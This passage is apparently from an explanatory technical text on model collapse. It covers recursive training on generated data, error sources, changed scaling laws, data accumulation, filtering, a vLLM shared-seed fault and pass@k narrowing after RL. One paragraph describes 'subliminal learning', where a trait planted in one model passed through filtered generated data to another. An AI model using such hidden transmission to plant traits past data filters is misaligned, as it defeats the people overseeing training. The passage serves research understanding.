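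The way the models generated text probably contributed to the narrowing. The researchers used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of sampling. This method seldom produces unusual text, even if the model has learned to assign it the right probability. Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al.*, also objects that the experiments discarded all or most of the earlier data at each generation, whereas developers usually add generated text to what they already have.

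### Could forgetting have contributed?

Catastrophic forgetting could have contributed to the collapse if each generation had started from the previous one's weights. The last model would then have gone through about ten successive rounds of training, and the damage from each could have added up. If every generation instead started from the original OPT-125m weights, each one passed only data to the next. In the version without the real articles, a generation 5 model would then never have trained on those articles, so it could not have forgotten them.

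The article is unclear about which of these happened. It says that each training cycle "starts from a pre-trained model", which suggests a restart, but also that the researchers used the model that did best on real validation text as "the base model for the subsequent generations". "Base model" could mean that the next model started from its weights, or only that it wrote the next model's training data.

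A later experiment, reported in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), avoids the problem by fine-tuning the original base model at each generation, never the previous generation's model. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, and ran ten generations. They began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text, and at each generation the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages for the next round of fine-tuning. The language still deteriorated, so collapse doesn't require damage that builds up in the weights. One round of fine-tuning can still make a model forget some of its pre-training, but here that damage didn't carry over into the next generation's weights.

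Whether collapse is a kind of forgetting depends partly on how forgetting is defined. In *The Curse of Recursion*, the 2023 preprint of their article, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish the two, as Xie and Hu do. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions caused by training on its own output as forgetting, and calls its own explanation "tautological". Under that definition collapse is always forgetting, but a developer can then no longer tell from the label whether to look for the cause in the weights or in the data.

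### Three loops for image models

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first posted in 2023, studied the same process in image generators. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease, and "autophagy" means self-consumption. They compared three kinds of loop:

- In the fully synthetic loop, each generation trains only on images from earlier models.
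- In the synthetic augmentation loop, it also trains on a fixed set of real images.
- In the fresh data loop, it also trains on new real images.

According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh data loop avoided degradation in these experiments. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that without enough fresh real data in each generation, either precision or recall gets progressively worse. Precision is the share of generated images that look real, and recall is how much of the variety in real images the model can produce. A model that draws only perfect pictures of one dog would have high precision and low recall.

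Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 image generators in a fully synthetic loop. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the images became stronger with each generation and was obvious by the ninth. The researchers suggest that the network's design may cause the pattern, in which case a larger sample of images wouldn't have removed it.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that compound over the generations.

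The main error comes from finite sampling. A dataset contains only some of the outputs a model could have produced, and rare outputs may be missing by chance. This error disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

Another error comes from the limits of the model family. Suppose the real data form two bell curves, each with a variance of 1, centred on −4 and 4, and the developer fits a single bell curve to them. The best fit is centred on 0 and has a variance of 17, so the model most often produces values near 0, where there are almost no real data. If this were the only error, it would happen just once, because the next developer would fit a single curve to data that came from a single curve and get the same one back.

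The last error comes from imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the training method may favour some solutions over others, or the loss may reward the wrong thing. Unlike the error from a limited model family, this one can recur at every generation.

A more flexible model can match the real distribution more closely, but it can also fit random noise in its training sample and pass that noise on to models trained on its output.

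### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The effect of finite samples is easiest to calculate for a single bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). A developer draws 100 numbers from it, estimates its mean and variance, draws 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeats.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies in the middle of the sample, these distances are slightly too small, and the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per generation:

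0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original.

The unbiased estimator divides by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the shortfall and keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless prove that the variance of any one series of models goes to zero with probability 1. Both results hold because, at any given point, most series have lost variance while a few have gained enough to keep the average up. For example, suppose a quantity is repeatedly multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one factor of each kind gives 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the quantity usually shrinks over many steps.

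With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically rises or falls by about 14% each generation. After 100 generations, the median variance is about 36% of the original with the unbiased estimator and 13% with maximum likelihood, so correcting the bias slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analyses the same process as a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its present one, and finds that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the old data.

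The mean of the curve also drifts. With the unbiased estimator, its squared distance from the original mean after 100 generations is on average about equal to the original variance. The last model may therefore produce values in a narrow range around a point away from the real data's centre.

The speed of collapse depends on the sample size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculate that the standard deviation of a Gaussian falls to zero after roughly n generations when each generation has n samples. With a million samples, this would take about a million generations. Sampling error alone can therefore hardly explain why the overall spread of a model's output would shrink within nine generations of training on a large dataset, although it affects rare events much faster.

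### How a rare token disappears

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001, and each generation learns the frequencies of tokens from 1,000 samples. The token appears once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Suppose each model is trained only on data generated by the previous one, and a rare pattern is expected to appear once in that data. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If it does appear, it faces the same risk in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two generations, 63% after three and 84% after ten.

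The token's expected frequency stays at 0.001, so if it survives ten generations, it appears on average at about six times its original frequency. Suppose 100 such tokens together make up a tenth of the original text. After ten generations, only about 16 of them are left, but they still make up about a tenth of the text, so a developer who measured only the total would miss the loss.

Common tokens last longer. A token that appears ten times on average has a chance of less than 1 in 20,000 of vanishing in the first generation. Suresh and colleagues find that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. If the loop continues long enough, only one token remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each token's chance of being the one left equals its original probability, which is 0.1% for the token in this example.

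A neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a lost token could return. The model may also have learned the token in pre-training, before the loop began. But developers often generate text with settings that remove rare tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest, so a discarded token doesn't appear however many samples the developer takes. Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer without removing them. If the temperature drops from 1 to 0.9, a token that was 500 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 1,000 times less likely.

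### Early and late collapse

In early collapse, the models lose information about the tail of the distribution. In late collapse, they converge to a distribution that hardly resembles the original data and often has very little variety. The tail usually disappears first because rare events are the easiest to miss in a sample.

Shumailov and colleagues saw both stages in small models they trained from scratch. In one experiment, a model learned to represent two separate clusters of points from 1,000 samples per generation. By generation 50, the points it produced formed the wrong shape, and by generation 2,000, it produced almost the same point every time. In another, an image generator learned handwritten digits from its predecessor's output. By generation 20, its images looked like a mixture of all the digits.

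The preprint describes the results for OPT-125m as only early signs of collapse. Over the generations, the models wrote more text that was very probable under the first model, but also some that it would practically never have produced. Collapse therefore involved more than losing some of the unusual things that people write, since the models also added unusual text of a kind people don't write.

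### Collapse as a change in scaling laws

Developers rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data increase. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that model-generated data change these laws, so adding more data may help much less.

They start with a power law for the frequency of items, which can stand for words, facts or skills. The i-th most common item has a probability proportional to i^−β. In their simplest model, the learner knows an item once it has seen it, so its error is the total probability of all the items it hasn't seen. With T training examples, this error is proportional to

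T^−(1 − 1/β)

For β = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as much data.

Now suppose the training data come from a model that produces only the k most common items. The learner can never see the others, and the error becomes approximately

T^−(1 − 1/β) + k^−(β − 1)

The second term doesn't depend on T. For β = 1.5 and a cut-off at rank 10,000, and leaving out constant factors, the errors are:

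| Training examples | Human data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 1 million | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.011 |

When a learner trains on few examples, generated data are almost as good as human data, because the learner wouldn't have seen the rare items anyway. With a billion examples, the error is eleven times as high as with human data. A small experiment could therefore miss a problem that becomes serious at full scale.

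The cut-off can also happen unintentionally, because a generator that learned from T₀ examples misses most items with a probability below about 1/T₀. This adds an error of about T₀^−(1 − 1/β). Dohmatob and colleagues argue that each further generation adds the same amount of error again.

This can hold only for a while, since the error can't exceed 100%. The result by Suresh and colleagues also suggests that the error grows more slowly when sampling is the only cause. If a word's lifetime is proportional to its original count, then after n generations the models have mostly lost the words with counts below roughly n. For β = 1.5, the combined probability of those words grows with the cube root of n, so the error after eight generations would be twice the error after one, not eight times. Deliberate cut-offs at every generation could make the error grow faster.

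To test the theory, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, but only about 0.6% have one of 10, so the rarer answers form a natural tail. On correct data, the model learned new divisors in sudden bursts. A model trained on another model's answers levelled off and failed to learn some divisors. The researchers call this "un-learning", although the new model had never learned those divisors; the skill was lost between generations, not from any one set of weights.

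They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 2.2 million Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. Each model read the first 96 tokens of a passage and wrote the other 32, which became the next model's training data. The first generated dataset was still useful, but adding more of it helped less than adding real text. The second was much less useful. They generated the text at a temperature of 0.9 with top-p sampling at 0.9, so the experiment combines the effects of finite samples and of deliberately excluding unlikely tokens.

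### Measuring collapse across generations

Perplexity on human text is the most common measure of collapse, but it barely changes when a model loses a single rare item. Suppose the probability a model gives to a token that makes up 0.1% of human text falls to a tenth of its former value. The loss on that token rises by 2.3, but the average loss rises by only 0.0023, which moves a perplexity of 34 to 34.08. If the same happens to 100 such tokens, perplexity rises to about 43.

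The text used to measure perplexity has to be written by humans. If a developer instead uses the original model to measure the perplexity of later models' output, most of the scores improve as collapse sets in, because the later models increasingly produce text to which the original model assigns high probability. Shumailov and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of these scores, which also revealed the few very improbable passages that an average would have hidden.

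Coverage of rare events measures the tail directly. The developer lists uncommon words, facts or sentence patterns from human data and counts how many the model still produces. The sample has to be large enough, because a model that gives an item a probability of 0.001 will fail to produce it in 37% of samples of 1,000, even if nothing has changed. With samples of 5,000, this falls to less than 1%. Comparing two runs of the original model shows how much coverage varies by chance.

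Lexical diversity is often measured as the share of distinct n-grams, or sequences of n words. The phrase "the cat and the cat and the dog" has seven pairs of neighbouring words, of which four are distinct, so the share is 57%. Longer texts repeat more pairs, so the developer should compare equal amounts of text. A model can also express the same idea in many different words. To measure semantic diversity, the developer can convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate the average distance between the lists.

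Accuracy on facts is more informative if the developer scores common and rare facts separately. The same applies to the mathematics test in the running example. Suppose 20 of its 500 questions need an unusual method, and the base model correctly answers 15 of those and 285 of the others. If later generations lose the unusual method but still answer the other 285 correctly, the total falls only from 300 to 285, while the score on the 20 unusual questions falls from 15 to 0.

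The tail measures should therefore change first. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare entities and other uncommon cases drops early, and they recommend watching for falling entropy and fewer distinct n-grams. Ott describes the same order, in which rare patterns fade while average performance appears stable, and factual accuracy declines later.

Experiments by Guo, Wu and Yiu show the order of loss in language in more detail. Low-frequency forms disappeared before common ones, and the rate of loss by frequency closely matched the way people regularise language (R² = 0.94). Constructions that depend on social or conversational context disappeared before purely grammatical ones. Regular word forms became more common in English, German and Turkish, where an irregular form may be correct but is harder to learn. The researchers also interpret a falling Zipf exponent as a sign of narrowing,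 which is doubtful because a lower exponent normally means frequencies fall more slowly and the tail is longer. The results come from one preprint with two models and five seeds per condition, so the exact order may not hold for other models.

One of their measures, compositional systematicity, improved before it got worse. It is the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, as when a model describes every act of giving with the same word order. Without filtering, it rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. To check whether the early rise merely reflected the removal of noise from natural text, the researchers started again from artificial passages with completely regular grammar. The score rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54 at generation 3, then fell to 0.33 by generation 10. A developer who tested only this measure and stopped after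 three generations would have concluded that training on generated text had improved the model.

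## When does training on generated data harm a model?

Generated data harm a model most when they replace the original data, so that each model learns only from the output of the one before it. If developers keep the original data and add generated data, language models in experiments mostly stop getting worse, but they gain much less than they would from the same amount of new real data. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In their review, Xie and Hu say that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse and that a collapsed model can hardly recover. The claim about recovery holds only if the real data no longer exist, because a developer who still has them can train a new model.

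### Replacing data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two ways of using generated data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. At each generation, they sampled a new collection of the same size from the latest model. They either replaced the previous data with this collection or added it to the original stories and all the earlier collections. Every model started from new random weights, so forgetting could not explain any decline in performance.

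The table shows the loss on original stories that the models had not seen:

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, data added | Generation 4, data replaced | Generation 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 125 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

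Replacing the training data with generated data raised the GPT-2 model's perplexity from about 6 to 18 over ten generations. With text sampled at the lower temperature, perplexity reached about 19,000. Adding the generated data to the existing data instead slightly improved every model.

The models trained on accumulated data also had more data, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but made each new collection as large as the accumulated one. The GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by generation 4, so dataset size explains only part of the difference. The "real" data in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the first model had learned from generated text, and that single round of training on a stronger model's output didn't ruin it.

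The results were less reassuring for image generators trained on photographs of faces. With replacement, the models eventually produced almost the same face every time. With accumulation, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the generated faces seemed to lose glasses and accessories. Yet the last model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to draw them even though they seldom appeared in its output.

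### Why the error stays bounded

Estimating an average shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from a sample, and the estimate is wrong by e₁. The researcher then generates a second sample of the same size around that estimate, which adds a new random error e₂. If the second sample replaces the first, the new estimate is wrong by e₁ + e₂. If the researcher combines the samples, the new error affects only half the data, and the estimate is wrong by e₁ + e₂/2. After n generations, the total errors are

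replaced: e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₙ

accumulated: e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

If the errors are independent and equally large on average, and each generation's data replaces the previous data, the expected squared error at generation n is n times that of the first generation. If the data accumulates instead, the factor is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove this bound for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs.

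The next table gives the error relative to the first generation. The last column shows what the error would be if all the added data were real.

| Generations | Replaced | Replaced by a growing dataset | Accumulated | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

Accumulation therefore prevents the error from growing without limit, but the generated data add no new information about the world. Every generated sample repeats the first sample's error e₁, so all of it stays in the estimate. Ten times as much real data would have reduced the squared error to about a tenth.

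The bound also depends on the errors being random. Suppose each generated sample is too low by the same amount b, for example because the developer always samples at a low temperature. After ten generations, the estimate is too low by 9b if new data replaces the old, and by about 1.9b if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error keeps growing, but slowly, reaching about 6.5b after 1,000 generations.

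### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask what happens when a fixed share of a growing dataset is synthetic. They also use linear regression. In their model, real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but the synthetic answers follow a slightly different rule. If the dataset is large compared with the number of inputs, the error on real data is approximately

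σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the noise in the answers, and p the share of examples that are synthetic. The quantity c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. Adding data reduces the first term but not the second, so the model eventually stops improving unless p falls towards zero.

With d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which the researchers class as very low quality, the errors are:

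| Training examples | Real data only | 1% synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |

The synthetic data barely affect the error at 10,000 examples but make it about a hundred times as large at 100 million. Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% of the training examples as an example of a share that can cause this. Their claim concerns what happens as the dataset grows, and doesn't mean that adding 1% of generated text noticeably damages a given language model. With a share of 0.1%, the second term would be only 0.000001, and the synthetic data would start to matter only at around 100 million examples.

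The result assumes that c² stays the same however much data the developer collects. This is reasonable if the generator has a permanent fault. But if its only fault is that it learned from a sample of n₀ examples, c² is about σ²d/n₀, and the second term is larger than the first only when n exceeds n₀/p². The new dataset would have to be 10,000 times as large as the generator's if 1% of it were synthetic, or 100 times as large if 10% were.

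Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data broadly, as any data whose distribution differs from the real one. Human-written examples with consistent mistakes in their answers would therefore have the same effect. The theorem applies to a fixed share of wrong data, whether people or models produced it.

The experiments support part of the theory. In small networks that recognised handwritten digits, improvement from additional data slowed and eventually stopped as the synthetic share increased. In GPT-2 models trained on a mixture of short stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model, even moderate amounts of the imitations slowed improvement, but the expected plateau did not appear.

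Among models trained only on the imitations, the deeper ones did better below 10 billion tokens, but the shallower ones did better above 30 billion. A model with more capacity can probably fit the generator's mistakes more closely.

In this theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding them. The researchers also simulated a method that repeatedly retrains the generator on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Its error again fell with more data, but it did worse than training on the real half alone.

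### How the definition decides the answer

The two theories are compatible because they define collapse differently. In the linear model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error after ten generations of accumulation is 55% higher than at the start. The model has not collapsed under their definition, which requires the error to grow without limit, but it has under a definition that counts any rise in error. It has also lost the benefit of more data, which Dohmatob and colleagues regard as collapse. The face generator that stopped drawing glasses would count as collapsed if the definition requires only the loss of rare features.

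*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the probability that a single series of models ends up far from the truth. Many theoretical results describe the average error over many hypothetical series, but a developer normally trains only one. With the refitted bell curve, for example, the average variance can stay constant while individual series collapse.

Definitions also often leave out how long collapse takes. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a model that learns the frequencies of a set of outcomes from D samples, with full replacement at each generation. The expected number of generations until the model can produce only one outcome is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. For a million samples and 1,000 equally likely outcomes, D times the entropy is about 6.9 million. They write that, taken at face value, this means total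 collapse poses "virtually no present threat". But an outcome that appears about once per dataset will probably disappear within a few generations, however large the dataset is.

Reporting the measured change is more useful to a developer than asking whether a model has collapsed. For example, a developer could report that the loss rose by 0.6 over four generations, or that half the rare words disappeared.

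### What a filter can add

A developer doesn't have to train on everything a model generates. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting from the generated data can prevent collapse. Suppose the developer in the running example wants to train on the base model's own answers to the 500 mathematics questions, of which 300 are right and 200 wrong. If a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, it passes 270 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The share of correct answers rises from 60% to 93%. In general,

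odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5 because checking adds information that the generator did not use when it wrote the answers, such as an answer key, program tests or a person's judgement. Checking can also be much easier than writing. For example, a verifier can run a program on known inputs without being able to write the program.

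If the verifier accepts 90% of the wrong answers as well, the odds don't change, and the filter only makes the dataset smaller. This can happen when a model reviews its own work, because whatever led it to write a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

Generated data can lose variety even when a filter judges correctness perfectly. If 99 of every 100 correct solutions use the same method, a filter that checks only the answer keeps that ratio. If the sample contains no example of the rarer method, the filter can't add one.

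Filters also miss properties that nobody can see in the text. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data with no apparent connection to owls. After training on these data, a copy of the original model also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered the data for proper format. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models.

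Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, trained a small network to choose which generated samples to keep. The outside information came from labels marking good and bad samples, which the network learned from. They report that the filter prevented collapse in simulations with a fixed number of samples per generation. However, their theorem assumes that the random error in each generation shrinks to zero, which doesn't normally happen with a fixed sample size. They also tested simple statistical distributions, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

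### Code models that train on their own programs

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared filters over five rounds of training. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. External filters required a program to compile or to meet simple limits on length and repetition. In self-review, the model kept the quarter of its programs to which it gave the highest probability or the highest rating.

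The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that passed HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming test. For each model, it gives the external filter and the kind of self-review with the best final score.

| Model | Before | No filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
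| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse with every method. These scores don't show that external filters work better, although Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. Self-review had the best final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, another programming test, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter. Some of the differences are only 2 or 3 points, close to the smallest difference that a test with 164 problems can detect.

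The external filters were weak because a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation filter accepted about 90% of the programs. An external filter that tested each program's output would be a fairer trial of verification.

Song and colleagues prove that when a model reviews its own outputs, filtering has no effect on the training data if the model gives the same acceptance score to everything it is likely to write. In their clearest example of self-review failing, the model's ratings of its own programs rose while its test scores fell.

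Some of the losses may be forgetting caused by repeatedly fine-tuning the same model, rather than an effect of the generated data. To separate the two causes, one could train a second copy of each model for five rounds on human-written programs, with the same number of examples and steps. If the copy declined as much, the generated data would not be the cause. One could also restart from the original weights in every round.

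### A sampling fault that looks like collapse

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) used that second design and found that a rapid loss of variety came from the software that generated the text, vLLM, which runs language models on many prompts at once. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of its probability to its random number. A seed determines these numbers, so if the user sets one seed for the whole batch, every prompt gets the same numbers at a given step.

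Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 and draws the unusually small number 0.05. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, its chance of being chosen is about 82%. With a shared seed, it has this advantage at the same position in every text where it is a plausible continuation. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the token more probable. If its probability rises to 0.4 and the next generation uses the same seed, its chance of being chosen rises to about 93%.

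Liu and Han tested four ways of setting the seed. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table shows the share of distinct four-word sequences after three generations:

| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all prompts, same in every generation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
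| Same for all prompts, new in every generation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Different for each prompt, same in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different for each prompt, new in every generation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Variety collapsed only when all the prompts shared a seed and every generation reused it. Seven models from five families lost most of their variety under these conditions but kept it with independent seeds. Sharing and reusing the seed eventually affected the weights too. After three generations, StableLM-2-1.6B began every text with the same phrase when it used the shared seed. Giving each prompt its own seed restored most of the variety, but 46% of the texts still began with that phrase.

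Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in data from a published study of model collapse that used Gemma-2-27B. The fault can't explain the results for OPT-125m, because that data was generated with beam search, which uses no random draws. The loss didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7, so a shared seed isn't always harmful.

Recursive training with independent seeds still made three of the eight models incoherent within three generations, while the other five changed slowly. The incoherent models' share of distinct four-word sequences stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats the same phrases. Perplexity, measured with a separate model, revealed the problem. A developer who tracks the variety of a model's output therefore also needs to check whether the text makes sense.

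### How much human data is enough?

Adding new human data in each generation is a more direct remedy. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, look for a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability. Their model accumulates both kinds of data, and they describe its long-run behaviour with the equation

change in θ = τ(θ) − θ + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε

Here θ is the model's distribution over possible outputs, θ₀ is the human distribution, τ(θ) is the model's distribution after temperature is applied, μ is the number of human examples per generated example, and ε is the training error. The term with μ pulls the model back towards the human data.

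Marchi and colleagues argue that an earlier analysis was too optimistic because it measured the straight-line distance between distributions. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outputs. One model uses only the first half, with equal probabilities, and another uses only the second half in the same way. The two models share no outputs, yet the distance between them is just 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which is at its maximum for two such models however many outputs there are.

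Their theorem gives a ratio of human to generated data that is sufficient for the model to stay near a stable distribution. They describe this ratio as a minimum, but they don't prove that a lower one would fail. For two equally likely outputs, a temperature of 1 and no training error, the theorem requires more than eight human examples for every generated one. But in this case any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model back to the human distribution, because τ(θ) equals θ at a temperature of 1 and only the term with μ remains.

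The theorem requires an even higher ratio of human to generated examples when a model has more possible outputs. For the error to fall in proportion to the number of possible outputs, n, the suggested ratio grows slightly faster than n^2.5, so doubling n would require at least 5.7 times as many human examples per generated one. A developer can't use this to plan a training mixture for a language model because the number of possible outputs is enormous.

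### Conditions outside the laboratory

As Schaeffer objected, developers usually add to their data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. They presume that both human and generated text are accumulating in these datasets, but we can't tell from the token counts how much of each the datasets contain.

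Accumulation isn't guaranteed, though. Developers filter and reweight what they collect, and generated text may come to outnumber human text on the internet. Song and colleagues describe how this could happen with software. AI tools write programs that end up in public repositories, other AI tools may review those programs, and developers collect the repositories as training data.

Much of the generated data in training comes from a different model, often a stronger one. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, collapse depends on whether a model's data can be traced back to an unstable source, such as a model that keeps retraining without any stable data. A model can train entirely on generated data and remain stable if the model that produced the data is stable.

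The developer in the running example, who fine-tunes once on legal answers from another model, is in this position. Errors in those answers can still harm the tuned model, but they cannot build up over generations. They could if the developer used the tuned model to write the answers for the next round. Keeping the original legal answers in the training data would then be a simple precaution, and an independent check of the new answers would be more useful than having the tuned model grade them.

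## Does training on a model's own answers narrow what it can do?

Training a model on its own successful answers usually makes it succeed more often on the first attempt. It also tends to make its answers less varied, and in many experiments the base model solves more problems than the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether such training removes abilities and whether it can create new ones.

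### Rejection sampling and RL with checkable rewards

In rejection sampling, a developer has the model write several answers to each problem, discards those that fail a check, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The developer can then repeat the process with the tuned model. Song and colleagues use the formula from the digit example, p(y) × r(y) / Z, to describe the answers that pass, except that r(y) is now the probability that the check accepts answer y.

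RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of program tests. It updates the model after each batch and also makes failed answers less probable. GRPO, the RL method in most of these studies, gives each answer in a group an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the problem has no effect on training. This happens 66% of the time for a problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts, and 99% for one that it solves in 0.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems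 that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

### Why probability concentrates

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 5%, and fails in the other 65%. Removing the failures and rescaling would give A 86% and B 14%. Rejection sampling is meant to produce this distribution, but with eight samples there is a 66% chance that none uses B. The next model's training data then contains no example of B for this problem, just as a rare token can disappear from a generated dataset.

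RL can favour A even with unlimited samples. In a simple model, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The average RL step then changes the logit of answer y by

η × p(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

where η is the learning rate. A and B earn the same reward, but A's logit rises six times as fast because the model writes A six times as often. By the time 99% of the answers are correct, A has a probability of 97.6% and B only 1.4%. Method B has become rarer even though it earned the full reward every time.

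A language model also uses the same weights for many problems. If A works on most of the training problems, training makes A more likely even on problems that only B can solve.

### Measuring the range with pass@k

Researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to find out what a model can solve at least occasionally. If each sampled answer to a problem has probability p of being correct, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

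Since p is unknown, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 selections, of which 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the selection formula is unbiased.

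In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves them with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and the tuned model with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

The tuned model is much better for someone who asks once, but the base model overtakes it at five attempts.

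In a real test, nobody would know that the tuned model's second probability was exactly 0. If 64 samples contain no success, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.046)⁶⁴ is about 0.05. A tuned model with that rate would have a pass@64 of about 97.5%, almost the same as the base model's. Even after 1,024 failures, the upper limit is still 0.3%. The developer in the running example should therefore be careful about calling any of the 40 lost questions unsolvable after 64 failed attempts.

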